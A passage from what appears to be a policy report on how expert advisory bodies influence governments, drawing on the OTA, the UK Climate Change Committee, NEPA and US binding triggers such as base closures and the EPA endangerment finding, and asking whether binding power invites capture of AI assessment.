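The simplest effect advice can have is to provide new knowledge. This effect is easy to trace for TAB's blackout study, because no other source had answered its question. It is less clear who learned from the study, since several of the members who had wanted it were no longer in the Bundestag when it came out.

An assessment can also change what people argue about. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to give more federal employees lie-detector tests, partly to find out who was leaking secrets. Jack Brooks, whose 1972 amendment had reshaped the OTA, chaired a House committee and asked the office whether the tests worked. The OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) found some evidence that they worked in investigations of particular crimes, but very little that they worked for screening people whom nobody suspected of anything.

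The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 makes nearly the same distinction. It bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors but lets them test employees, under certain conditions, when investigating a specific theft. The OTA probably helped establish this distinction, and supporters of the ban cited its review. But trade unions had campaigned against the tests for years, and many states already restricted them. Congress also exempted the government, whose tests had prompted the OTA's review.

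The clearest case of a report becoming law comes from France. In 1990 local protests led the government to suspend its search for a burial site for long-lived nuclear waste. Christian Bataille, a Socialist member of parliament, studied the problem for the French parliamentary office and proposed more research before anyone chose a solution. A law of December 1991 ordered up to 15 years of research into three options, including burial, before parliament returned to the question. The law can be traced to his report because Bataille was also the bill's rapporteur in the National Assembly, and the law commonly goes by his name. But the case tells us little about advisers who have no vote, and the government also badly needed a way out of the deadlock.

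### The experts Congress stopped inviting

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, looked for patterns in who testifies to Congress. They collected records of 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by the organisations they came from.

Ban and colleagues studied the effect of closing the OTA by comparing committees that had used the office heavily with committees that had not. Two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, had requested 55 reports between 1990 and 1995, while the Small Business Committee had requested one. The method, difference-in-differences, measures how the gap between the two groups changed after the closure, which excludes the effects of anything that influenced all committees equally. It works only if the groups were following similar trends before the closure, and Ban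 and colleagues found no sign that the trends diverged before 1995.

After the two committees lost their in-house experts, they also drew a smaller share of their witnesses from think tanks and universities. That share had averaged 7.3% before the closure and fell by at least 24% of that level, roughly from one witness in 14 to one in 18. The drop persisted in later Congresses. The total number of witnesses also fell, but it recovered.

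A plausible explanation is that a committee needs some expertise to know which experts to call and what to ask them. If so, the OTA both supplied its own knowledge and helped members use other people's.

The result is less secure than the size of the dataset suggests, because only two committees lost an office they relied on. The figures would look much the same if those committees' new chairs were simply less interested in academics. Congress also cut committee staff, who find and prepare witnesses, in 1995. The comparison committees lost staff too, so the comparison should remove most of the effect of the cuts, but committees with technical subjects may have needed their staff more. Ban and colleagues suggest the staff cuts as one reason the two committees did not make up for the loss of the office.

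The study also measures whom committees heard, not what they enacted. But it suggests that advice may be most useful early, because committees invited more researchers and officials when they were exploring an issue, and more unions and trade associations once they had a bill to consider. The OTA's slowness therefore mattered, since a study that arrived after the bill had probably missed the period when members were most open to it.

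### How Britain's duty to respond works

Nobody was ever required to respond to the OTA, so its record can't show what happens when a government must respond to its advisers. The best-documented test of such a requirement is the UK's *Climate Change Act 2008*. The Act's main target, which Parliament tightened in 2019, is to cut net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. The government must also set interim carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five years, about 12 years before each period begins.

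An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget. The secretary of state must take the advice into account and may choose a different level, but must then publish the reasons. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the budget before it becomes law. The government must then prepare policies that can meet it.

The committee also reports every year on whether the country is keeping to its budgets, and recommends further action. Under the Act's *Part 2 The Committee on Climate Change*, ministers have until 15 October to answer the report's points in a document they present to Parliament, though they can extend that deadline by order. As energy secretary, Miliband issued *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament* (2024) on 17 December that year. The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee*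 (2025) is dated 29 October.

The committee could have had more power. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) reports that David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative opposition, wanted independent experts to set the targets. The Labour government refused and kept the decision for ministers. The Commons passed the Act with 465 votes in favour, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

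### How often do ministers take the advice?

UK governments of both main parties have set the level of all seven carbon budgets in line with the Climate Change Committee's advice, apart from small differences in accounting. In February 2025, the committee recommended an 87% cut in emissions from 1990 levels for the latest budget, which covers 2038 to 2042. Miliband (2026) proposed a budget at that level on 2 June 2026.

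The yearly recommendations have done much worse. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, read the government's answers to 592 of them from the 2009 to 2020 reports. The government accepted 23%, and only about 2% of the 592 in full. (The 2% in the abstract seems to be a share of the accepted recommendations, but that would be about three, and at least seven were accepted in full.) The fuller counts come from Dudley's doctoral thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (2023), on which the article is based.

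| Government's answer | On cutting emissions | On adapting to climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, in full or in part | 105 (22%) | 29 (27%) |
| Non-committal | 153 (32%) | 26 (24%) |
| Rejected in part | 209 (43%) | 48 (44%) |
| Rejected in full | 17 (4%) | 5 (5%) |
| Total | 484 | 108 |

More than nine in ten of the government's 592 answers were neither full acceptances nor flat refusals. The government flatly refused 22 times and fully accepted even less often. One refusal came in 2012, when the committee wanted stricter enforcement of the motorway speed limit and ministers replied that this was a matter for the police.

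These figures are a rough measure of influence. A government can accept a proposal and never carry it out, or accept something it was going to do anyway. Most of the full acceptances on adaptation concerned a national programme that the law already required. In some of the partial rejections, ministers said, sometimes correctly, that existing policy already did what the committee wanted.

The right acceptance rate is also unclear. One committee member told Dudley that if ministers accepted everything, people would wonder whether the committee was doing its job. A government official thought the committee should not be able to impose its advice, since "you might as well not have an energy minister". The official also found some of the proposals politically naive.

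The government accepted 43% of the committee's recommendations on cutting emissions from 2009 to 2011, but only 18% from 2012 to 2020. People who worked for the committee remembered a "honeymoon period" that ended around 2011. By then the committee was moving from power stations to harder subjects, such as how people heat their homes, and the political consensus behind the Act was weakening. The duty to respond stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the drop.

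The duty to give reasons probably helps explain the better record on carbon budgets, because a budget is a single number and a minister who departs from it has to defend the departure in public. But a target is also easier to accept than a policy, as officials told Dudley, and ministers who set one for 12 years ahead will rarely be in office to meet it. That probably matters too, and the British record doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

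### Targets without policies

Britain met its first three carbon budgets (2008 to 2022) and is well on track for the fourth, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Emissions are now about half their 1990 level. But almost half the fall since 2008 came from electricity generation, and transport, heating and farming have changed much less.

The gap is widest for 2030. Britain has promised under the Paris agreement to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by then, a tougher goal than the carbon budgets for the period. The committee found credible plans for only 44% of the cuts still required. The government's plan contained no policies for another 17%.

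Part of the pressure on ministers has come from judges. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the plan for the sixth carbon budget unlawful because it gave too little detail about how the government would meet the target. In May 2024 it ruled the replacement plan unlawful too. The court was enforcing the duty to plan for a budget that Parliament had already made law, which is separate from the duty to answer the committee. The Act therefore doesn't show what advice does on its own, because ministers are also bound by a target and might have paid less attention to the committee's reports without it.

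### The end of the consensus

Having no power over policy did not keep the committee out of party politics, though the scientists who designed the OTA might have hoped it would. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won power. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party then leading in the polls, had promised to "ditch net-zero". Some of the attacks treated the committee as if it set policy. The Conservatives said that the Act forced governments to introduce specific policies, which it does not, and Badenoch told a magazine that the committee wanted people to eat insects, which Carbon Brief calls untrue.

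The Commons still approved the seventh carbon budget on 24 June 2026, by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Holder (2026), in *'A decisive moment'*, reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens backed it and the Conservatives and Reform opposed it. The UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 a day earlier to add a statement of regret about energy prices and lost industry. The statement did not block the budget.

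The argument had at least become public. ECIU's *debate on Carbon Budget 7* points out that the sixth carbon budget never had a full debate in the Commons because a small committee of members dealt with it. A duty to respond can bring advice to a legislature without making most of its members look at it.

The UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion to repeal the Act, scheduled in the Commons for 2 September by Andrew Bowie, a Conservative. Such motions rarely lead to a law without government support, so the serious threat to the Act is a change of government.

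Ministers can also leave the Act alone and weaken the policies under it. In June 2026 the committee urged the government not to weaken the rule requiring carmakers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles. By October campaigners feared ministers were about to retreat. BusinessGreen's *'Climate climbdown'* (2026) describes their letter, which warned that decisions on electric cars, heat pumps, Heathrow airport and the Rosebank oil field could together breach the carbon budgets. The next day John Healey, the chancellor, announced a "new course on energy" centred on keeping bills low, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). The duty to respond does not prevent this, as long as ministers answer the committee's next report.

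### A duty a court can enforce

American environmental law imposes a stronger duty. The National Environmental Policy Act, in effect since January 1970, requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a dam. The agency must describe the likely harm, compare alternatives and publish a draft for comment. If it leaves out something important, a court can stop the project until the agency corrects the statement.

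The agency may then choose the most harmful option. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State, the Supreme Court said that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the resort to wipe out the entire local herd of mule deer. The law binds the agency only to a procedure, which is the third of the five degrees of force.

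A duty to assess a project can change what gets built. In 1970 a judge halted the Trans-Alaska Pipeline because the government had not properly assessed it, and the Interior Department took until 1972 to issue its final statement. During the delay, engineers gave up their plan to bury nearly all of the pipe and decided to put more than half of it above ground, so that the hot oil would not thaw the frozen soil. Government geologists deserve much of the credit for this change, because they had warned about the soil before the statement appeared. But without the judge's order, the companies might have started to dig before anyone acted on the warning. In 1973 Congress passed a law declaring the statement sufficient and cutting off most further lawsuits.

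Requiring environmental impact statements slows agencies down. The White House Council on Environmental Quality calculated that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and final statements often ran to several hundred pages. Agencies have a reason to write long statements, since a court may punish them for omissions but not for excess detail. In 2023 Congress set limits of two years and, for most statements, 150 pages.

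The agency that wants to approve a project also oversees the statement about it, which the OTA's designers would have disliked. In Britain, by contrast, independent experts write the assessment, but policies can go ahead before the government replies to it.

### Does a duty to respond produce only paperwork?

Officials who must answer every report can learn to answer without committing themselves. In 2019 the Committee on Climate Change asked for contingency plans in case low-carbon power projects ran late or collapsed. The government replied with a page about existing schemes, noting that builders had finished the base of one unit at the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant. Dudley counts this as a partial rejection that avoided the point. The committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, described the government as having "a plan for a plan" in *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019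 Progress Report* (2019).

The committee also has some reason to make its advice easier to accept. The government was 59% less likely to accept a recommendation on cutting emissions if it included a delivery target, such as a quantity or a date. Recommendations with targets are also the easiest for outsiders to check. An adviser who wanted a high acceptance rate would leave the targets out, and then nobody could tell whether accepting the advice had changed what the government did. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, sensibly advises committees to stay clear and direct, so that they can hold governments to their answers.

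But the paperwork does have uses. Several officials told Dudley that they had cited the committee's recommendations in arguments between departments and in bids for Treasury money. A written answer also gives the committee something to follow up. On adaptation, the government was nearly five times as likely to accept a repeated recommendation as a new one. Persistence may not be the reason, since the committee could have dropped its hopeless proposals and repeated the ones that ministers were warming to. Repetition made no clear difference to whether the government accepted advice on cutting emissions.

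Some of the effect is slower and harder to measure. In 2016 the committee called for decisions by the mid-2020s on how to heat buildings without fossil fuels, and it repeated the request in 2017 and 2019. Its staff say that officials gradually accepted the idea of replacing gas boilers. One government official agreed that the committee works mainly indirectly, through the press and outside groups, and thought its recommendations had no direct effect on the government's ambition. Another pointed out that other groups were giving similar advice, so nobody can say how much of the change the committee caused. So far the results are modest. Installers fitted about 52,000 heat pumps in existing homes in 2025, while the government expects around 250,000 a year by 2030.

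Better drafting could prevent some of the evasion. Under the Act, a minister who departs from the advice on a carbon budget must publish reasons, but the yearly reply only has to respond to the points raised, and a page about Hinkley Point C arguably does that. A stricter law could make ministers accept or reject each recommendation and explain every rejection. This would make it harder for them to avoid giving reasons, though it wouldn't ensure that the reasons were good.

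Stricter wording would do less to shorten the delay. Heating policy can still work after several years of incomplete answers because boilers last for a decade or more, but an AI model may be obsolete by the time a minister receives the same advice a second time.

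## What happens when an expert finding triggers action?

Binding triggers sometimes work, but politicians often find a way around them. No parliamentary office has ever had one, so the evidence comes from other fields, and the best-known cases are five American laws. About 120 major military bases closed because independent commissions put them on a list. Presidents mostly ignored a legal duty to respond to warnings about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Under a law meant to end the federal deficit, official deficit forecasts kept coming out just below the limit. The government withdrew a scientific finding that had obliged it to regulate greenhouse gases, and Congress abolished a Medicare payment board before it had any members.

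### A warning with no penalty

Medicare gets part of its money from dedicated sources, mainly payroll taxes and patients' premiums, and most of the rest from general taxation. In 2003 some members of Congress worried that the share from general taxation would keep growing, and a law passed that year required Medicare's trustees to forecast it annually. If the trustees expect the share to exceed 45% of Medicare spending in the current year or any of the next six, and reach the same finding a year later, they issue a "Medicare funding warning". The president must then send Congress a bill in response within 15 days of presenting the next budget.

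The duties on Congress are weaker. As the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) explains, party leaders have to introduce the president's bill within three working days, and special rules make it harder for committees to block consideration of the subject. But Congress does not have to pass anything, and no automatic cut follows if it fails to. Either chamber can also change the special rules by a simple majority.

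President George W. Bush objected to the requirement that he propose a bill on the day he signed the law. Under the Constitution, the president recommends measures that he judges "necessary and expedient", and Bush took this to mean that Congress could not order him to propose one. He still sent a bill in February 2008, after the first warning. That July the House suspended its special rules for the rest of the session, and in January 2009 it suspended them for the next two years. The Obama administration called the duty "advisory and not binding" and sent no bill.

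By April 2022 the trustees had issued 11 warnings. In response, presidents had proposed one bill and Congress had enacted no laws. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, counted the June 2026 warning as the ninth in a row.

The constitutional objection to making the president propose a bill is probably weak. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law lets the president choose what the bill contains, and that no court has held that Congress can never require a proposal. But no court has enforced the duty either, so a president who ignores it risks only criticism from members of Congress. British ministers do respond to their climate advisers, though they can do so without taking much action.

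The threshold gave politicians another reason not to take the warnings seriously. In the Congressional Research Service's worked example for 2012, the general share was 50.5%. Congress could have lowered it to 45% by raising payroll taxes by $32.5 billion. But payroll taxes pay for hospital care, from a fund that general taxation hardly supports, so the increase would have satisfied the trigger without reducing the burden on the general budget that had worried Congress. Cutting Medicare's spending on doctors and outpatient care would have saved the general budget money, but reaching 45% that way would have required $108.2 billion of cuts.

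The forecasts seem to have stayed fairly honest. The trustees include three members of the president's cabinet, yet they have kept issuing warnings that the president is supposed to act on. They had little reason to distort the forecasts, because the president could ignore the warnings without consequence.

### A forecast that set off spending cuts

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 attached a much harsher consequence to a forecast. It set a ceiling on the federal deficit for each year from 1986 to 1991, falling to zero in the last. If forecasts put the deficit above the ceiling by more than a set margin, the president had to order across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security pensions and some other spending were exempt.

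Because Congress did not trust the president's staff to make the forecast alone, the White House's Office of Management and Budget and the Congressional Budget Office each estimated the deficit and the cuts it required. They sent their figures to the comptroller general, the head of the General Accounting Office, who settled the differences and told the president what to cut. The president could not change the amounts.

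The first round cut $11.7 billion from the 1986 budget. A few months later, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The majority reasoned that deciding what the president must cut is part of carrying out a law, which the Constitution leaves to the executive branch. The president appointed the comptroller general, but only Congress could remove him. The Court held that Congress may not keep that power over an officer who performs executive functions. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided* reports that the Court also rejected the idea that the job was mere arithmetic, because the comptroller general would use "his independent judgment" in projecting revenue and spending.

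The Court's majority cared about who could dismiss the comptroller general, whether or not anyone had tried. In dissent, Justice Byron White thought the danger was imaginary, because Congress had never removed a comptroller general and would have needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to do so.

The ruling matters for any expert body that serves a legislature. An office like the OTA, whose director answered to a board of senators and representatives, could not have ordered the executive branch to act. Congress can still let such an office's findings affect congressional procedure. In 1995, for example, it made the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates grounds for an objection on the House floor.

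Congress ratified the cuts already made and then had to find someone else to trigger future ones. In September 1987 it chose the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the president can dismiss at will. This solved the constitutional problem, but the official now responsible for the forecast worked for a president who wanted to avoid the cuts. The same law raised the deficit ceilings and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

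| Fiscal year | Ceiling when the president proposed the budget | Deficit the president's budget forecast | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $144 billion | $143.6 billion | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $107.8 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $136 billion | $129.5 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $100 billion | $92.5 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | $64 billion | $63.1 billion | $269 billion |

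These figures overstate how much anyone deliberately skewed the forecasts. The Act required the president's budget to meet the ceiling, which a president could do by proposing cuts that Congress was never going to make. The pattern also began before the White House office took over the trigger. A recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks explain much of the last two gaps.

Other evidence is harder to dismiss. Each October, the White House office made the estimate that decided whether cuts would happen. In October 1988 it forecast a deficit for the coming year just below the $146 billion that would have triggered the cuts, and the actual deficit was $153 billion. An error of that size is ordinary in budget forecasting, but the office's estimates were too low every year. The Congressional Budget Office, which did not work for the president, usually forecast larger deficits. In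 early 1990 it expected a deficit about twice as large as the one in the president's budget. This could happen without anyone falsifying anything, since a forecaster can choose the more optimistic of several defensible assumptions about growth and interest rates.

The Act also didn't penalize optimistic deficit estimates. Only the October estimate counted, and if the deficit later came in higher, nobody had to make up the difference. Congress exploited this too, for example by moving a military payday from one fiscal year into another.

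When the forecasts did call for cuts, politicians usually softened them. In late 1987 Congress replaced $23 billion of cuts with a negotiated budget deal, and in 1989 it kept only part of a $16 billion round. By the summer of 1990 even the White House's figures implied cuts of around $100 billion, which neither party would accept. That November Congress replaced the system with annual spending limits and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. These rules applied to decisions Congress controlled, whereas a deficit also depends on the economy. They lasted until 2002 and worked better, though the strong growth of the 1990s made them easier to keep.

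### A list that Congress had to reject whole

A duty to study an action can become a way to prevent it, as happened with military base closures. Bases are hard to close because each one supports thousands of jobs in some member of Congress's district. A 1977 law required the Pentagon to notify Congress and study the effects, including environmental ones, before closing a large base. Members used the delay to fight closures, and over the next decade the Pentagon closed hardly any major bases.

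In 1988, at the urging of Dick Armey, then a junior Republican congressman from Texas, Congress let an independent commission draw up a list of military bases to close. A 1990 law made this a regular procedure for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995, and Congress later authorised another round for 2005.

The defence secretary first published the criteria, which gave priority to military value, and then proposed a list of bases to close. The commission held hearings and visited bases, and it could change the list if the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole, though he could send it back once for changes. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to pass a resolution rejecting the entire list. If Congress did not, the Pentagon had to close every base on the list within six years.

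The first four rounds closed 97 major bases, and the 2005 round closed about two dozen more. Congress never rejected a list. The House voted against rejection by 381 to 43 in 1989, 364 to 60 in 1991, 343 to 75 in 1995 and 324 to 85 in 2005. The Senate did the same in 1993, by 83 to 12.

Most members of Congress had no threatened base, and those who did could save it only by rejecting the whole list, which would have cost their colleagues the savings. A member could vote to reject the list, lose, and still tell voters at home that he had fought for them. Even a majority might not have been enough to block the list, because the president could veto the resolution.

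The courts did not intervene either. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania sued to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, but in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Supreme Court refused to review the decision. It held that the commission's report was not final, because the president could still reject it, and that the law left that choice to him.

The commission did use its own judgement. In 2005 it kept open the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, and the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine, both of which the Pentagon had wanted to close. But the Pentagon was mostly asking for permission to do what it already wanted, so the base commissions are an easier case than a trigger that forces a department to act against its wishes.

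Congress stopped authorising base-closure rounds partly because it came to distrust how presidents and the Pentagon used them. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the closure of two large air force depots, in California and Texas, but tried to keep their work there under private contractors. Republicans accused him of courting two big states before an election. The Pentagon used the 2005 round to reorganise itself as well as to save money. The Government Accountability Office later found that the round's cost had risen from about $21 billion to $35 billion, while its expected savings over 20 years had fallen from about $36 billion to $10 billion. The Pentagon asked for another round every year from 2012 to 2017, and Congress refused each time.

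Within a round, bases closed unless Congress acted to stop it. But each round needed a new law, so Congress could prevent further rounds by doing nothing. Members whose districts had suffered from closures could not stop a list, but they could help block the law needed for the next one. The drafters probably accepted this weakness to get the design passed.

### A finding that became the target

The federal government's duty to regulate greenhouse gases grew out of one sentence in the Clean Air Act. Under that sentence, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "shall by regulation prescribe" standards for pollutants from new vehicles that, in his judgement, contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. Once the agency makes this *endangerment finding*, the law requires the same agency to regulate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*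 explains. Nobody else has to approve the finding. Politicians can stop the regulation only by changing the law or getting the agency to withdraw the finding.

Environmental groups asked the EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, and it refused in 2003. The agency argued that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that regulating them would be unwise even if they were, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). According to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal*, the Court required the agency to decide whether the gases endangered the public, and then either regulate them or give a valid scientific reason for not doing so.

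The Bush administration put this off. In December 2007 the EPA e-mailed a draft finding to the White House, where officials declined to open the message, the *New York Times* reported in 2008. The agency issued the finding in December 2009, under President Obama, and set standards for cars in 2010. It later made similar findings for other sources and set limits for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

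The duty to regulate did not specify how strict the standards had to be. During President Trump's first term, the EPA left the finding in place but weakened the standards. An agency can therefore comply with this kind of trigger and still do very little.

In August 2025, during his second term, the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding itself, relying partly on a report by five scientists whom the Energy Department had picked to criticise mainstream climate science. Two environmental groups sued. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court found in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, public records and a fair balance of views.

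The EPA mostly avoided the scientific dispute in its final repeal, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, published on 18 February 2026. It based the repeal on the claim that the Clean Air Act never gave it power to regulate these gases from vehicles, which is close to what it argued in 2003. It also said that vehicle standards would be futile because they would make too little difference to the climate. The law firm Jackson Walker, in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, interprets this as a deliberate choice to argue about legal authority instead of climate models.

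Opponents of the regulations attacked the finding because the Act made regulation automatic once the finding was made, so arguments about cost became arguments about whether the finding was valid. The Salata Institute's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* describes the finding as a scientific judgement that the agency must make without considering policy or cost. An official who accepted that greenhouse gases were dangerous could weaken regulations they thought too expensive, but could not lawfully refuse to regulate. To escape the duty altogether, opponents had to dispute the science, dispute the law or persuade Congress to change it. Congress had not done so, although the House passed a bill in 2011 to remove the EPA's authority.

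The repeal took effect in April 2026, and opponents are challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* lists health and environmental groups, a trade union, a group of young people, and Massachusetts with 24 other states and territories as challengers. The same court upheld the finding in 2012, but the law firm Davis Polk notes that the ruling relied on a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, which held that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the Act means, so the 2012 ruling protects the finding less, but the EPA's new reading gets no deference either.

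The case has moved slowly. Watts Up With That?, a blog that favours the repeal, complained in mid-August that the court had set no timetable for the main arguments (*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). Oddly, the challengers themselves have asked for delays. In their July motion, quoted by Menton (2026) in a post of the same title, they say that the EPA replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public had commented, and they ask for time to have the agency reconsider. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects them of stalling. A delay could help them if a new president took office in 2029 before the courts had finished.

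On 14 September 2026 the EPA also repealed most of the carbon limits it had set for power plants in 2024, and environmental and health groups sued within days. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Proposes Repeal of Power Plant Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes a proposal, issued the same day, to give up the agency's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from power plants.

The administration has been inconsistent. Chemnick (2026) reports in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that the Justice Department was telling the Supreme Court that the EPA, not the states, is the country's main regulator of greenhouse gases. It needed that argument to help oil companies fight a lawsuit by Boulder, Colorado. If the courts accept the EPA's view that it has no authority, no future president could restore the finding without a new law. If they reject it, the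 finding and the duty to regulate could return.

### The board that never met

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board to hold down Medicare's costs. If Medicare's chief actuary forecast that spending per patient would grow faster than a set rate, the board had to propose savings. The health secretary had to carry them out unless Congress passed its own plan that saved as much. If the board made no proposal, the secretary had to write one. The law barred the board from rationing care, raising premiums or cutting benefits, so most of the savings would have come from payments to doctors, drug companies and other providers.

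Health spending grew slowly in those years, and the actuary never made the finding. No president nominated anyone to the board. Doctors' groups and drug companies lobbied against it, and some Republicans called it a "death panel", although it could not ration care. In November 2017 the House voted by 307 to 111 to abolish it, with dozens of Democrats in favour, and repeal became law in February 2018.

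Medicare had already had a similar experience with a formula Congress adopted in 1997 to stop spending per patient from growing faster than the economy. From 2002, Congress passed laws year after year to override the formula, and it scrapped it in 2015 (Medical Xpress, 2023). Doctors lobbied hard each time, and the planned cuts grew as Congress postponed them, so each override made the next one harder to avoid.

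### What went with compliance, and what with evasion?

| Case | Finding that set off the duty | Who had to act | How politicians could stop it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare warning | Trustees forecast a general share above 45%, two years running | The president, then party leaders in Congress | Ignore it or suspend the rules | One bill after the first 11 warnings, and no law |
| Deficit law | An official forecast exceeded the ceiling by more than the margin | The president | Change the law | Some cuts, hopeful forecasts, then replacement |
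| Base closures | A commission's list, once the president approved it | The Pentagon | Reject the whole list within 45 days | About 120 major bases closed, but no round since 2005 |
| Endangerment finding | The EPA judged that a pollutant endangered the public | The EPA | Change the law or withdraw the finding | Regulation from 2010, then repeal in 2026 |
| Medicare payment board | An actuary forecast excessive growth | The board or the health secretary | Pass a plan with equal savings, or change the law | Repeal before any use |

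Compliance seems to depend a good deal on what happens if politicians do nothing. The listed military bases closed unless politicians intervened, whereas nothing changed if a president ignored a Medicare warning. But a default was not enough on its own. The deficit law also made cuts by default, and Congress kept changing it because the cuts hit programmes in every district and most members wanted to escape them. Base closures hurt only a minority of members, and the rest shared the savings.

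Distorted findings appeared where the forecaster both worked for the party that had to act and had something to lose from the result. The White House budget office was in that position after 1987. The Medicare trustees also worked for the president, but he had nothing to lose from their warnings. The base commissions could impose large losses, but their members did not run the bases, and the commissions closed down after each round. The EPA met both conditions, and its finding changed when the president did. Whether the 2009 finding or the 2026 repeal is the distortion depends on the merits. The scientific evidence that greenhouse gases are harmful is very strong, and the EPA chose not to base its repeal on disputing that evidence.

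Repeal is harder to predict from a trigger's design. The payment board and the doctors' formula both threatened the income of well-organised groups year after year, and neither lasted. The endangerment finding also imposed large, continuing costs on industry, yet it survived 16 years, including one hostile administration. Courts upheld it, and no administration proposed to withdraw it until 2025. The Medicare warning has been law since 2003, probably because it has been so easy to ignore, so a trigger's survival is poor evidence that it works.

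Five cases can't establish how often any of this happens. All five come from one country, whose president and Congress often belong to different parties and can block each other. Three concern federal budgets or health costs, and none concerns a new technology. The base commissions had a default, a single package, temporary powers and Pentagon support for the closures, so nobody can tell from their record which of these mattered most. The five cases do support two narrower conclusions: a legal duty to act does not guarantee action, and a trigger can work even when it hurts powerful members of Congress.

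The well-known examples are also a skewed sample, because people write about triggers that cause a fight. Since 1975, Social Security pensions have risen automatically with an official measure of inflation in nearly every year. When government statisticians report that prices have risen, the Treasury owes billions of dollars more without a vote in Congress. Economists have argued about whether the measure overstates inflation, but the mechanism has lasted half a century. Almost nobody thinks of it as a binding trigger, perhaps because it sends money to tens of millions of voters. A trigger that stopped a company from releasing an AI model would have no comparable group of people receiving money from it.

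## Does binding power invite capture?

Binding power probably raises the risk of capture because it makes an assessment body a more valuable target. Advisory bodies also face pressure, though it more often affects what they study than what they find. Binding power is most dangerous when findings leave room for judgement and assessors depend on someone with a stake in the answer. AI assessment leaves a lot of room for judgement, and AI companies hold much of the evidence assessors need.

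### Who can bend an assessment?

Several kinds of group can capture a public body, meaning that they bend its judgement towards their own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the usual explanation for capture by industry. Companies have more money than the general public and care more about any one rule, so regulation tends to drift towards what they want, even without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that many groups besides the AI industry could try to sway a central AI regulator, and counts this as a reason not to create one.

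| Source of pressure | How it works | Example involving advice only |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed industry | It controls the evidence | Deutsche Telekom did not supply information that Germany's blackout study needed |
| Political overseers | They choose subjects and leaders | The OTA's board picked the topics and sidelined the advisory council |
| The executive | It chooses the experts | The US Energy Department picked five critics of mainstream climate science to write a report in 2025 |
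| Funders | They can stop paying | Danish governments cut the Board of Technology's grant and later ended it |
| The experts' own profession | Experts favour the problems they work on | Scientists advised Congress on programmes in which they worked |

Not all of these examples prove capture. Withholding data or cutting a grant gives someone leverage, but doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The Energy Department's report is the clearest case, since a court found that the department had broken a law requiring a fair balance of views. None of these advisers could force anyone to act, so a body can come under all five kinds of pressure without having binding power.

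Professional bias is easy to miss because it needs no outside pressure. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that corporate initiatives and technical research have set the priorities of AI safety, and that harms such as addiction and the loss of skills get too little attention as a result. A panel of security researchers would probably rank the risks differently from a panel of child psychologists, even if both were honest.

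### Does power corrupt an assessor?

The academy panel that advised Congress in 1969 expected pressure to corrupt any agency that could clear technologies for use. The panel's argument depends on four claims: power raises the stakes of a finding, higher stakes draw pressure, pressure changes findings, and an assessor that only advises avoids the problem.

Binding power raises the stakes, but how much depends on what a finding triggers. If a finding only obliges a minister to reply within 60 days, the company loses very little. A 90-day suspension could erase its lead over a rival. Advice can also have high stakes. The OTA's missile defence study had no legal effect, but it threatened a president's promise, and his administration attacked the office for it.

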